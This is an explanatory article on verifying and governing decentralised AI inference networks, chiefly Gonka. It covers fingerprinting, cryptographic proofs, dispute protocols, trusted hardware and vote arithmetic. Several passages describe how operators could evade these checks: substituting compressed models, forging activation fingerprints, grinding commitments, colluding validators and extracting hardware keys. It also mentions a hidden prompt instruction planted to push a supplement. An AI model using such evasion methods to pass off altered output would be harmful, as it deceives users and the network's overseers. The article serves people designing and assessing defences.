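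The test needs public weights, a known way of picking tokens and an agreed seed. Users don't need the seed if they set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. But an operator could then run the right model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

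Without a shared seed, a validator can still measure how likely the answer is under the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the average likelihood of its answers matched that of the original model's answers. The check then did little better than chance at detecting the compressed model, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

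### How large the penalty has to be

Checking every request would add considerably to the network's costs, so most designs check a random sample. If validators check a share p of requests, the chance that they catch at least one of n dishonest answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of answers are checked, a node that gives 300 dishonest answers has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of being caught at least once. A single dishonest answer still escapes 99 times out of 100. To deter it, the expected loss must exceed the gain, so p × P must be greater than g, where p is the chance of detection, P is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating once. At a 1 per cent checking rate, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain, or more than 200 times if checks detect only half of the dishonest answers examined.

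Gonka, the network that bases votes on computing capacity, uses this approach. According to Gonka's *Glossary*, validators check between 1 and 10 per cent of tasks, and fewer as an operator's reputation rises. Gonka's *Architecture* adds that they do so after the user has the answer. An operator caught cheating loses its rewards for the whole epoch (about 24 hours), and the user gets a refund. These are the network's own statements, and there seem to be no independent measurements of how many cheats its checks catch.

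The penalty looks large enough to deter ordinary cost-cutting. An operator that answers thousands of requests a day saves less than a hundredth of a day's rewards by cheating on one. If it cheats on all of them, validators will almost certainly catch it, and it profits from cheating only if it saves more than it would have earned.

The penalty is much weaker against an operator who profits from the content of an answer. Suppose an operator earns $50 a day and can make $1,000 by altering one answer that a trading program relies on. If the network checks 1 per cent of answers, the operator's expected loss is 50 cents. To deter the operator, the network would need a deposit of more than $100,000 that it could confiscate.

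An operator can also exploit the reputation rule by behaving well until its check rate falls, then cheating. It can expect a check after about ten dishonest answers at a 10 per cent rate, but only after about a hundred at 1 per cent. The rule works best when past conduct predicts future conduct, which it may not do after an operator sells its machines or loses control of them to a hacker.

Large penalties also make false alarms expensive. If an honest operator undergoes 100 checks a day and each check wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest answers, the operator has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure a day. If one failure costs a day's rewards, few people would want to run a node. To keep the daily risk of a wrongful penalty below 1 per cent, the network would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000, or would have to require several failures before it penalises an operator.

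### Validators who collude or skip the work

In Gonka, every operator can act as a validator, so operators check each other's answers. Suppose the network assigns each check to one validator at random, and a third of these checks go to validators who collude with a cheating operator. They approve everything, so the effective checking rate falls from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Validators who approve answers without running the model have the same effect, even if they aren't colluding.

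| Share of requests checked | Dishonest answers before a 95% chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 1%, with a third of checks worthless | 448 | 150 |
| 1%, with half of checks worthless | 598 | 200 |

The system weakens gradually at these levels. The danger grows if colluding operators can influence who checks whom, because they could then direct all their checks to one another. Gonka's *Architecture* describes no specific protection against colluding validators.

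A panel of three validators deciding by majority would help only a little and would triple the cost of the checks. If a third of all validators collude, they control 26 per cent of randomly chosen panels, compared with 33 per cent of checks by a single validator. A group that controls a panel can also convict honest operators.

When most nodes are honest, a validator who approves everything is nearly always right, so validators are tempted to skip the checks. Gonka makes operators finish their assigned checks before they can collect their rewards, and lets them submit overdue checks during the next epoch. This stops operators from ignoring the task, but they can still submit invented results unless the network can distinguish those from real ones.

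One remedy would be to mix answers known to be wrong into the ones validators check. If one check in 50 is such a trap, a validator who approves 200 answers without checking them has a 98 per cent chance of approving at least one trap. The traps have to look like ordinary requests, and whoever creates them has to keep them secret.

Allen and colleagues describe a different approach, the "game of coding", which pays participants only if their results are close to one another. It can work even when most participants are dishonest, as long as the dishonest ones want to be paid and not simply to cause damage. Researchers have tried it on training small models. Allen and colleagues warn that a participant might hide harmful behaviour in results that are close enough to be paid, because two models with nearly the same weights can still behave differently.

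### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a node and a validator disagree, someone has to decide who is right. Dispute protocols do this without a vote and without repeating the whole computation. Allen and colleagues describe the basic procedure, which some blockchains already use for ordinary programs:

1. Both parties run the computation and record a short digital fingerprint of the machine's state after every step.
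2. Each submits one fingerprint that covers its entire record, so that it cannot change the record later.
3. A referee asks both for the state halfway through. If the two states match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
4. The referee keeps halving until it finds one step where both parties agree on the state before it but not after it.
5. The referee carries out that step itself and penalises whoever was wrong.

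A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The referee can be a smart contract if the final step is small enough.

This works poorly for AI models in its original form, because recording every change to memory takes too long. Verde, a protocol for both inference and training, divides the work into much larger units, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The referee then needs the whole program and enough computing power to carry out one unit, so Allen and colleagues consider Verde unsuitable for direct use in smart contracts. Verde also needs at least one honest party that has run the same computation, as Song points out, because a dispute starts only if someone repeats the request.

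The parties' results also have to match exactly when both are honest. Verde's software library fixes the order of additions so that different kinds of GPU give identical results. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that exact repeatability added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. In another arrangement, which splits each layer across several GPUs, it reduced communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. These figures are for training, and those for inference may differ.

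TAO, another protocol, lets operators keep their usual software. It sets limits in advance on how far honest results may differ for each operation, using both the mathematics of rounding and measurements on different machines. If a result is disputed, the protocol finds the operation where the difference exceeds the limit. If the mathematical limits don't settle the dispute, a committee repeats the operation, which brings back some of the risk of collusion.

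Disputes also take time, and the network cannot treat a result as final until the objection period ends. By then, a user in a conversation will have read the answer. The protocol determines who gets paid, but it cannot undo anything the user did after reading it.

### Fingerprints of activations

A validator can learn more from a model's activations than from its text, because activations differ slightly even when two models pick the same token. Storing them is expensive, however. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, which take up 8 kilobytes. Ong and colleagues reduce this to 8 bytes with their method, TOPLOC:

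1. After every 32 tokens, the node takes the activations of the last layer and selects the 128 largest values and their positions. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. It calculates a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through those 128 points, and stores the formula's coefficients. They fit in 258 bytes.
3. The validator runs the prompt and the answer through the model in one pass and finds its own 128 largest values.
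4. It puts its own positions into the node's formula and compares the results with its own values. The node fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude, or if the finer differences are too large on average.

For a model with 13 billion weights, the node took an extra 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues tested three models on different GPUs and with different software. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every response, produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. With a threshold of 38 mismatches, the check raised no false alarms in these tests and caught every altered prompt and substituted model.

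The method is much less certain to detect small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit computation, and they did not test compression of the attention cache. They expect minor changes to a prompt and light retraining to be hard to detect. They also warn that a malicious user might search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, which would make honest nodes fail the check.

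The most serious gap is that a valid fingerprint doesn't prove the correct model wrote the text. An operator can generate an answer with a small, cheap model, or write it by hand, and then run the correct model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe such fingerprints as proof only that a text and its activations are consistent. The operator still has to own enough hardware for the correct model, but one pass over a finished text costs less than generating it token by token. An operator who wants to alter answers may accept that expense.

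A network can close much of this gap by also checking how the node picked its tokens, as Token-DiFR does. Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when training INTELLECT-2, where contributors' machines generated text for the model to learn from. The *INTELLECT-2* paper describes further checks on token choice and on the data. Validators test random batches, reward contributors for valid ones and penalise them for invalid ones.

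Karvonen and colleagues also developed a more compact fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The node and the validator use the same random recipe to combine the activations into a few numbers, and Activation-DiFR then measures the distance between the results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit compression with a score above 0.999 from two tokens, while the text-only test needed 300. When the node and validator had different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit attention cache as reliably as TOPLOC did with 32. Like TOPLOC, it is also weak at establishing who wrote the text.

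In split serving, a fingerprint from the last layer shows that something went wrong but not which operator caused it. To identify the operator, a network would need fingerprints at every point where one operator passes activations to the next, and validators would have to rerun the blocks one by one.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

The methods so far need someone to repeat the work and report the result honestly. A cryptographic proof removes that need. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that is tied to those exact weights but doesn't reveal them. For each request, the node returns the answer and a proof that a computation with those weights and that prompt produces it. Anyone can check the proof with much less computation than running the model takes, and a cheating node has practically no chance of constructing a valid proof of a false statement.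 Many of these schemes use "zero-knowledge" proofs, which can also keep the weights or the prompt secret.

Producing the proofs is slow. For zkLLM, a system from 2024, Karvonen and colleagues give 986 seconds for the commitments and 803 seconds for the proof of one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Ong and colleagues extrapolated from this that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take several weeks. Their estimate is probably too high because it assumes a separate proof for every token, and one proof can cover several. In Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), doubling a text from 8 to 16 tokens increased the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Song considers FlashProve the most efficient complete system, and cites a proving time 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the same text.

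Most proof systems also require whole-number arithmetic, but GPUs use rounded decimals. The operator has to convert the model, and the proof applies only to the converted version. Lim and Yong compared their converted TinyLlama with the original at more than 334,000 positions, and the most likely next token was the same at only about 85 per cent of them. A network could serve the converted model to everyone, but users would get a noticeably different model. If it serves the original, the proof does not establish which computation produced the answer.

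#### Proving only a sample

Lim and Yong reduce the work by having the node prove only part of the computation. They divide the model into pieces, and the node commits to the activations between all of them before it learns which pieces it must prove. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, proving 5 of 163 pieces took 1,259 seconds on a computer with 2 terabytes of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

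Each audit samples the first and last pieces and three others chosen at random. A single false piece among the remaining 161 therefore has a 1.9 per cent chance of being selected, and it would take 160 separate audits to reach a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The check gives mathematical certainty only about the sampled pieces, so the operator's chance of being caught is calculated the same way as under ordinary random checks.

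The random choice of which pieces to check also has to come from outside the node. If the node derives that choice from its own commitments, it can keep changing them until the sample misses the false pieces. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small model. They recommend that the node register a single set of commitments before anyone publishes the random number that determines the sample.

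Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to prove what an ordinary GPU computed, without converting the model. In a test on a model with only 0.6 billion weights, a proof took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU and about 10 milliseconds to check. By design, the default setting lets an operator replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent makes proving take 6.6 times as much computation. The work comes from one independent researcher, and nobody else seems to have reproduced the results.

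#### Cheaper commitments

Other designs save time by omitting the full proof. In a method that Allen and colleagues describe, the node commits to all its activations. The validator then picks one number in the output at random and traces it back through the layers, checking at each step that the activations and weights are consistent. The node needs only milliseconds of extra time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies this kind of method to Llama-2-7B. The node commits to 192 tables of activations, about 50 million numbers in all, but reveals only the relevant row of each. This works well against an operator who runs a different model, but it is harder to stop one who invents activations to deceive the validator. Allen and colleagues list protection against this as an open problem.

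*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for validators without a GPU. The validator asks for evidence about the layers that matter most for the output. The paper reports that, on Llama 2, the scheme added 0.97 per cent to the node's time and checking took 0.12 per cent of the inference time. This would let far more people, including ordinary users, act as validators. The scheme needs a trusted party to set it up, and its protection against wrong answers is statistical.

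### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment lets a user check a node's work using a signature from the chip instead of repeating the computation. When the node starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If that software also checks the weights before loading them and signs each answer, the user has evidence of which model produced the text.

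Allen and colleagues call this approach highly efficient, because nobody has to run the model twice or construct a long proof. It also needs no tolerance for rounding differences. It is reliable only if the signing key stays secret and the chip's protections hold. Song objects that users therefore have to trust the manufacturer. The method also works only on hardware that supports it.

In autumn 2025, university researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on these protections. All three use a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Server chips encrypt their memory, but to save time, many always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An attacker who watches the connection can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets.

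The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and those for the other two less than $1,000. With TEE.fail, the researchers extracted signing keys from Intel servers with modern DDR5 memory. They also showed that an attacker could make an AI program appear to run under the protection of Nvidia's GPUs when it did not. Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access out of scope for these products.

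That may be reasonable for a cloud company that locks its data centres and has a reputation to lose. In an open network, the operator has the machine and a motive to attack it. An operator who extracts the key can sign statements about software that never ran, so the signature no longer shows which model answered or whether the prompt stayed private. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend trusted hardware only where users have some reason to trust the operator. A network could admit only machines in known data centres, or continue to check random answers from nodes with trusted hardware.

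### Audits of commercial providers

Several companies sell access to the same public models, so researchers can compare the providers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the model, run at several levels of precision.

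Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original, as its advertising implied. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the original. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format and an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The audit found different configurations but did not establish that any provider had secretly substituted a model.

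Karvonen and colleagues also cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some providers' versions of the model were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference in how they called external tools. That measure is coarse and does not show whether the cause was compression, a bug or something else. Bugs can have large effects. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its own service had prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks. Some users who wrote in English received answers with Thai or Chinese characters.

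These results come from companies with reputations and customers to lose, so they are a poor guide to how often anonymous operators cheat. They do show that a network cannot treat every deviation as fraud. It has to publish the exact weights, numerical precision, conversation format and system prompt before it can fairly penalise an operator for departing from them.

### Who chooses the reference

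All of these methods compare a node's work with a reference that someone else chose, so none can show that the reference model is safe or that its configuration is sensible. Lim and Yong also point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, but somebody still has to confirm that those weights belong to the model the network advertises.

One hidden instruction in Ong and colleagues' experiments was to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health. TOPLOC detected the instruction because it was not in the approved prompt. If the network had included the instruction in that prompt, TOPLOC would have passed nodes that used it and failed any node whose operator removed it.

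## Voting power based on computing capacity

Gonka measures how much AI work each operator's machines can do and distributes votes in proportion. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, only operators have voting power, so owning the network's coin, GNK, or sending requests to its models brings no votes. Gonka's *Voting on Proposals* mentions an exception that few people use, in which coin holders assign coins to an operator and vote with the resulting share.

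Operators vote on which models to approve and on software upgrades, network settings and payments from a common fund. Anyone can submit a proposal by depositing 500 GNK. Voting normally lasts 48 hours, or 12 hours for an expedited proposal.

### The timed capacity test

Gadaev, Liberman and colleagues, in *Transformer-Based Proof-of-Work*, describe the original test, which they call a Sprint. They are members of Gonka's own team. The test works like this:

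1. Every machine derives the same random number from the latest state of the ledger. It uses that number to build a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with about 5.5 billion random weights. It also generates a target, which is a list of numbers.
2. The machine runs the transformer on many inputs. Each input depends on the shared random number, the operator's public key and a counter that changes every time.
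3. After each run, the machine takes the last list of numbers in the output, scales it to a standard length, shuffles it in a way that depends on the counter, and measures its distance from the target. If the distance is below a set limit, the input counts as a hit. About one input in 900 is a hit.
4. When time runs out, the operator submits the counter values of its hits, and other operators rerun them to check.

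An operator's voting weight is its share of all valid hits. If n_i is the number of hits from operator i, then

W_i = n_i / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N)

A machine that processes 900,000 inputs should produce about 1,000 hits, give or take 3 per cent due to chance. If it submits 1,000 of the network's 50,000 valid hits, its owner gets 2 per cent of the votes.

The random weights change for every test, so nobody can prepare for one. Shuffling the output prevents an attacker from starting with a near miss and improving it step by step. Gadaev and colleagues therefore argue that trying inputs one after another is the fastest method. They support this with research on random neural networks and an analogy with Bitcoin, but do not prove that no shortcut exists.

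According to Gonka's *Announcements* (2026), a log that community members maintain, the network introduced a separate test for each approved model in April 2026. It multiplies an operator's score on a test by a coefficient for that model to get the operator's weight. The network also repeats the test at random times, and an operator that fails a repeat loses its voting power and leaves the active group.

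In July 2026 Gonka disclosed a flaw in how its network sampled results for checking. Operators could pass off copies of the same work as new work, which gave them more weight, and so more pay and votes, without more machines. Gonka said it had caught one operator doing this, but did not specify in the announcement how much weight the operator gained.

### From test score to votes

An operator does not get full voting power for its score alone. Gonka's *Collateral* sets out a rule under which 20 per cent of an operator's weight counts unconditionally. The other 80 per cent counts only if the operator locks up enough GNK, part of which it can lose for wrong answers or for going offline. The formulas are:

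required deposit = weight × 0.8 × 4.2 ngonka

active weight = 0.2 × weight + (deposit / required deposit) × 0.8 × weight

An operator with a weight of 1,000 must deposit 3,360 ngonka to vote with its full weight. It votes with 200 if it deposits nothing and 600 if it deposits half. Depositing more than the required amount adds no voting power, so a coin holder without machines cannot buy votes this way.

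The deposit is also tiny. One GNK is a billion ngonka, so 3,360 ngonka is about 3.4 millionths of a GNK. Submitting a proposal, by comparison, requires a deposit of 500 GNK. If the published units are correct, losing the smaller deposit would hardly deter anyone, and in practice only hardware limits an operator's votes.

Until October 2026, an operator that claimed more capacity got more votes immediately. An upgrade that month, v0.2.16, limited voting power to the capacity that the network had confirmed in the previous epoch (an epoch lasted about 23 hours in mid-2026). New capacity still earns rewards immediately. If an operator with a confirmed weight of 100 adds machines and reaches 300, it earns rewards on 300 but votes with 100 until the network has confirmed the rest. New operators and those returning after an absence start with no votes.

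This rule delays a buyer of votes by about a day. An ordinary vote lasts 48 hours, long enough for two epochs, and the network counts each operator's power at the end. Someone who rents GPUs when a vote opens could apparently still use them in that vote. The rule gives better protection in a 12-hour expedited vote, where only machines that joined before the vote opened can count.

The October upgrade also introduced challenges, which force an operator to stop serving requests and take the capacity test with all its machines. The challenger locks up a payment, which the operator keeps if it passes. Only accounts on an approved list can issue challenges, so whoever controls that list has some power over the other operators.

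### Approving a model

Gonka ran a single model, Qwen3-235B, until the end of April 2026. By mid-August its operators had approved Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and retired Qwen. Outside developers trained all of these models and published the weights. These votes therefore decide which finished models the network runs, not how they are trained.

In Proposal 101, for example, a team called kaitaku.ai and a contributor called vbgd0 proposed adding GLM-5.3-Flash to the models that have a capacity test and removing Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Operators voted on 9 and 10 September 2026 and passed the proposal with 309,308 units of weight in favour, 3,168 abstaining and none against.

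The proposal specified the exact version of the weights, a maximum text length of 400,000 tokens and an 8-bit attention cache. It also set how strictly validators compare answers and how much weight the model receives. One vote therefore settled the choice of model and much of its configuration. The published settings include no standing instructions or content filters.

The two removed models stayed in the network's catalogue, but operators could no longer gain weight by running them. Weight determines an operator's votes and its share of newly issued coins, so they had little reason to keep running those models.

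After operators vote to approve a model, enough of them must also choose to run it. Operators declare that they intend to run the model, and the network then checks that there are enough of them, that they hold enough weight, and that more than two-thirds of all weight either belongs to them or is delegated to them. If so, they have about 43 minutes to load the model before the next capacity test. Kimi failed this check on 2 May because the operators who wanted to run it held less than 30 per cent of the weight, but it became active two days later. DeepSeek also failed its first check and qualified for the next epoch.

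Some configuration decisions happen outside the votes. In August, operators approved one exact version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Within days, Gonka announced software that let operators with newer GPUs load a repackaged copy from another publisher, with some of the weights in a different 4-bit format. Gonka described the precision as the same. The announcements record no separate vote on that copy.

### Steering operators with rewards and penalties

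Operators can choose which approved models they run, but their choice affects their income and votes. The coefficients are the main incentive. Suppose a server scores 10,000 on MiniMax's test and 11,000 on DeepSeek's. With the September coefficients of 0.3024 and 0.246, it earns a weight of 3,024 for MiniMax and 2,706 for DeepSeek, so its owner gets more income and votes by running MiniMax. If the network raises DeepSeek's coefficient to 0.30, the server's weight for DeepSeek rises to 3,300, which gives its owner a reason to switch.

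The best model to run depends on the hardware. When Gonka added DeepSeek in August with a coefficient of 0.214, it calculated that servers with Nvidia's H200 chips earned the most weight by running MiniMax, B200 servers by running Kimi, and B300 servers by running DeepSeek. Eight B300 chips running DeepSeek earned 3.37 times as much weight as eight H100 chips running MiniMax.

Votes on coefficients also affect future voting power. In May, an upgrade cut Kimi's coefficient from 1.26 to 0.78, so an operator lost 38 per cent of the weight it earned from Kimi even if it changed nothing on its machines. Gonka's stated reason was that new software had changed how fast the models ran. A majority could also raise the coefficients for models that suit its own hardware, which would give it more weight and make later votes easier to win. The announcements record no case of this.

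#### Target shares

Since October 2026, operators have also voted on the share of the network's computing capacity that each model should have. The targets are 33.34 per cent for MiniMax and 33.33 per cent each for GLM and DeepSeek. The software then adjusts the coefficients once an epoch, normally by 0.5 to 5 per cent, to move capacity towards the targets. Proposal 115 set these limits in the middle of the month:

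| Model | Coefficient in September | Permitted range since October |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.3024 | fixed at 0.3024 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.62 | 0.558 to 1.556 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.246 | 0.2214 to 1.240 |

If too few operators run DeepSeek, its coefficient can rise to five times the September level without another vote. At 5 per cent per epoch, the increase would take about a month.

When a model exceeds its target, the excess counts at the lowest permitted coefficient. Suppose DeepSeek's coefficient is 0.6 and the model attracts 40 per cent of capacity. The first 33.33 points count at 0.6 and the other 6.67 at 0.2214, for an average of about 0.54. Operators running DeepSeek then earn about 10 per cent less for the same work, which gives some of them a reason to leave.

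Gonka says that operators initially base the targets on demand estimates and outside data, such as usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many AI models. The plan is to use the network's own usage figures eventually. Users have no vote, so they influence the targets only through demand.

#### The penalty for making no choice

Operators also lose weight if they ignore a model. Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC* lists their options for each approved model, with the approximate effect on their weight:

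| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Run the model | no loss |
| Delegate to an operator that runs it | 5 per cent of weight moves to that operator |
| Refuse to delegate | 10 per cent loss |
| Make no choice | up to 15 per cent loss |

The penalties exist because operators holding two-thirds of the network's weight must confirm the capacity scores for each model. Without delegation, most operators would have to run a model before that model could join. An operator that delegates lends its weight to these checks without running the model. It has to trust the operator it picks, because if that operator doesn't take the test, the network treats the delegating operator as if it had made no choice.

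Under the penalty, operators who voted against a new model or cannot run it still have to give up some weight, unless another of their own nodes runs it. Operators can vote to waive the penalty. In June they added GLM-5.2 and postponed its penalty so far that it was effectively switched off, to see how many operators would volunteer to run the model. GLM-5.2 was not among the three active models that Gonka listed in mid-August, and proposal 101 removed it in September. This suggests that approval alone attracted little capacity, although Gonka had also set the coefficient so that the best-suited servers gained only about 2 per cent by switching from MiniMax.

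### Quorum and turnout

Gonka counts a vote by three rules:

- At least 25 per cent of all voting power must take part. Abstentions count towards this quorum.
- If more than 33.4 per cent of the votes cast are "no with veto", the proposal fails and the proposer loses the deposit.
- Otherwise the proposal passes if more than half of the votes other than abstentions are "yes". An expedited proposal needs more than 66.7 per cent.

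Since the last two rules count only votes cast, a small part of the network can decide for everyone. Suppose total voting power is 100 units and only 25 take part. A proposal passes with 12.6 units in favour and 12.4 against, so just over 12.5 per cent of all voting power is enough. To veto it, opponents need more than 33.4 per cent of the 25 units, or about 8.4 units.

| Turnout | Share of all voting power needed to pass | Share of all voting power needed to veto |
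|---|---|---|
| 25% | just over 12.5% | about 8.4% |
| 50% | just over 25% | 16.7% |
| 75% | just over 37.5% | 25.1% |
| 100% | just over 50% | 33.4% |

The middle column assumes that nobody abstains and that opponents vote an ordinary "no". If they all vote "no with veto", supporters need about two-thirds of the votes cast, or 16.7 per cent of all voting power at minimum turnout. Abstentions help supporters. With 20 per cent of all voting power abstaining and 5 per cent in favour, a proposal reaches the quorum and passes.

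Votes on Gonka have repeatedly failed to reach the quorum. Proposal 104, in September 2026, would have approved a new version of DevShard, the software that handles requests, and paid contributors 91,300 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar. It got 25,291 votes in favour and none against, but failed because turnout was about 6 per cent. It passed a few days later, when its supporters resubmitted it as Proposal 105.

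The October upgrade that delayed voting power for new capacity at first failed in the same way. It missed the quorum as proposal 109, although no one voted against it. It passed as proposal 112 after its supporters moved 104,150 USDT in contributor payments into a separate vote.

The 6 per cent figure implies a total voting power of about 420,000 units, which the table uses to estimate turnout in the September votes. The estimates are rough because voting weights change every epoch.

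| Proposal | Subject | Yes | Abstain | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | New DevShard version | 312,476 | 0 | 74% |
| 101 | Add GLM-5.3-Flash, remove two models | 309,308 | 3,168 | 74% |
| 102 | 350,350 USDT for an integration with Ledger | 146,903 | 5,568 | 36% |
| 103 | 15,500 USDT for two conference passes | 184,762 | 0 | 44% |
| 104 | New DevShard version and payments | 25,291 | 0 | 6% |
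| 105 | Proposal 104 again | 123,754 | not stated | 29% |

Proposals 100 and 101 both drew exactly 312,476 units, so the same operators probably voted on both. Turnout doesn't seem to follow a proposal's importance, since the one on conference passes attracted more votes than proposal 105. This may be partly because proposals are so frequent. Their numbers rose from 92 to 115 between late July and mid-October, or about two a week.

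None of the six proposals received a vote against it, but some operators may have opposed them without voting. Opponents can do better by not voting when a vote requires a quorum. If supporters hold 24 per cent of voting power and opponents hold 2 per cent, voting "no" raises turnout to 26 per cent, which meets the quorum, and the proposal passes. If the opponents don't vote, turnout is too low and the proposal fails. The tallies don't show how many absent operators were opposed and how many paid no attention.

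These results come from Gonka's announcements. The ledger stores the votes, so anyone can check the count, but no one seems to have independently reviewed the tallies.

### The founding team's guardian nodes

The project team runs three of the voting nodes, called genesis guardians. Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* explains that they exist to prevent a hostile takeover while the network is small and to respond quickly to attacks. At the start of each epoch, the software gives them a combined voting power of 0.33334 times everyone else's total, split equally among them regardless of the guardians' own computing capacity.

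If all other operators together have 300,000 units, each guardian gets 33,334 and the three have 100,002. Their combined share of the total is

0.33334 / 1.33334 = 25.0004%

An upgrade in May 2026 reduced the guardians to this level and set the quorum at 25 per cent. This is the share the formula is meant to produce. There seems to be no independent published measurement of the guardians' actual share.

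The table of thresholds shows that 25 per cent of voting power can be enough to pass or veto a proposal alone at ordinary turnout. Gonka states that it is too little for either, which is true when nearly everyone votes. The guardians can veto any proposal on their own if total turnout, including theirs, is below about 75 per cent. If turnout is below 50 per cent, as it apparently was for proposals 102, 103 and 105, they hold a majority of the votes cast. Other operators could still stop them with the veto option, but would need about 12.5 per cent of all voting power to do so.

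The guardians' share is slightly above the quorum, so in theory they could pass a measure even if nobody else voted, although rounding in the software might leave them just short.

The guardians can affect a result as much by not voting as by voting. Each should have about 8.3 per cent of all voting power, so the 6 per cent turnout on proposal 104 means that none of them voted. Together, the three would have reached the 25 per cent quorum on their own. Without them, operators holding a third of the remaining voting power must vote to reach it. Gonka may have intended the guardians' absence to leave the decision to the other operators. In other cases, including the expedited votes on models in June, it announced in advance that it expected the guardians to support the proposal.

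The extra voting power ends automatically when total power reaches 15 million units and the network has passed a certain block on its ledger. The network has already passed that block, but total power was only about 420,000 units in September 2026 and would have to grow more than thirtyfold. Operators could vote to lower the threshold and end the arrangement sooner, but the guardians can vote on that too.

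The guardians also gained influence through delegation. In June, Gonka suggested that operators who didn't run Kimi could delegate to a guardian. In July, two guardian servers failed at once, and a large share of the delegations for Kimi depended on one of them. Kimi lost the two-thirds majority it needed, and the operators who served it dropped out of its group. Operators removed and reapproved Kimi in two expedited votes so that it could restart. Gonka then told operators never to delegate to guardians.

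### How concentrated the votes are

The Nakamoto coefficient, a common measure of concentration, is the smallest number of parties whose combined share exceeds a control threshold. Adding up the parties' shares from largest to smallest until the total passes the threshold gives this number. If eight operators hold 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of the votes, the two largest have exactly 50 per cent, so it takes three to exceed half, and the coefficient is 3. For a threshold of one-third, the two largest are enough, and the coefficient is 2.

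The result therefore depends on which kind of control is measured. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) calculates separate coefficients for preventing false entries on a ledger and for keeping the ledger running. Gonka uses blockchain software from the Cosmos family, and a post on the Cosmos forum, *[IDEA] Improve the Nakamoto Coefficient*, gives an example. If 100 validators hold 1 per cent each, 34 of them can halt the chain, but they cannot censor individual transactions.

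Bitcoin miners combine their computing power in pools. ForkLog's *What is the Nakamoto coefficient and how is it calculated?* lists the shares of the three largest pools in May 2025 as 30.6, 17.1 and 15.4 per cent. Together they held 63.1 per cent, which gives a Nakamoto coefficient of 3 for majority control.

The Nakamoto coefficient counts accounts unless someone investigates who owns them. Chainspect's *What is the Nakamoto Coefficient?* points out that two validators that look separate on the ledger may belong to the same person. One team runs Gonka's three guardian accounts, for example, so they should count as one party. At a turnout below 50 per cent, that party has a majority of the votes cast, so the coefficient for winning an ordinary vote is 1, as long as opponents don't use the veto. Halting the ledger takes more than a third of all voting power, so the guardians would need other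 operators with at least another 8.4 per cent. Whether one operator has that much depends on how the remaining 75 per cent is divided.

No one seems to have published a Nakamoto coefficient for Gonka or an independent study of how its weight is distributed. 6block's *Gonkascan*, an explorer for Gonka's ledger, collects each participant's weight in every epoch. Anyone could use these figures to calculate a coefficient for accounts, but finding out which accounts share an owner would take further research.

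*Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) examined ten blockchains that base voting power on stake and found that a small group of validators held much of that power. The study did not include Gonka, and GPU ownership may be distributed differently from token ownership.

That study proposes giving each validator votes equal to the square root of its stake. An operator with 10,000 units would then have 100 votes and one with 100 units would have 10, so a hundredfold advantage would shrink to tenfold. This would be risky in a network where accounts are free, because the larger operator could split its 10,000 units among 100 accounts with 10 votes each and have 1,000 votes in total.

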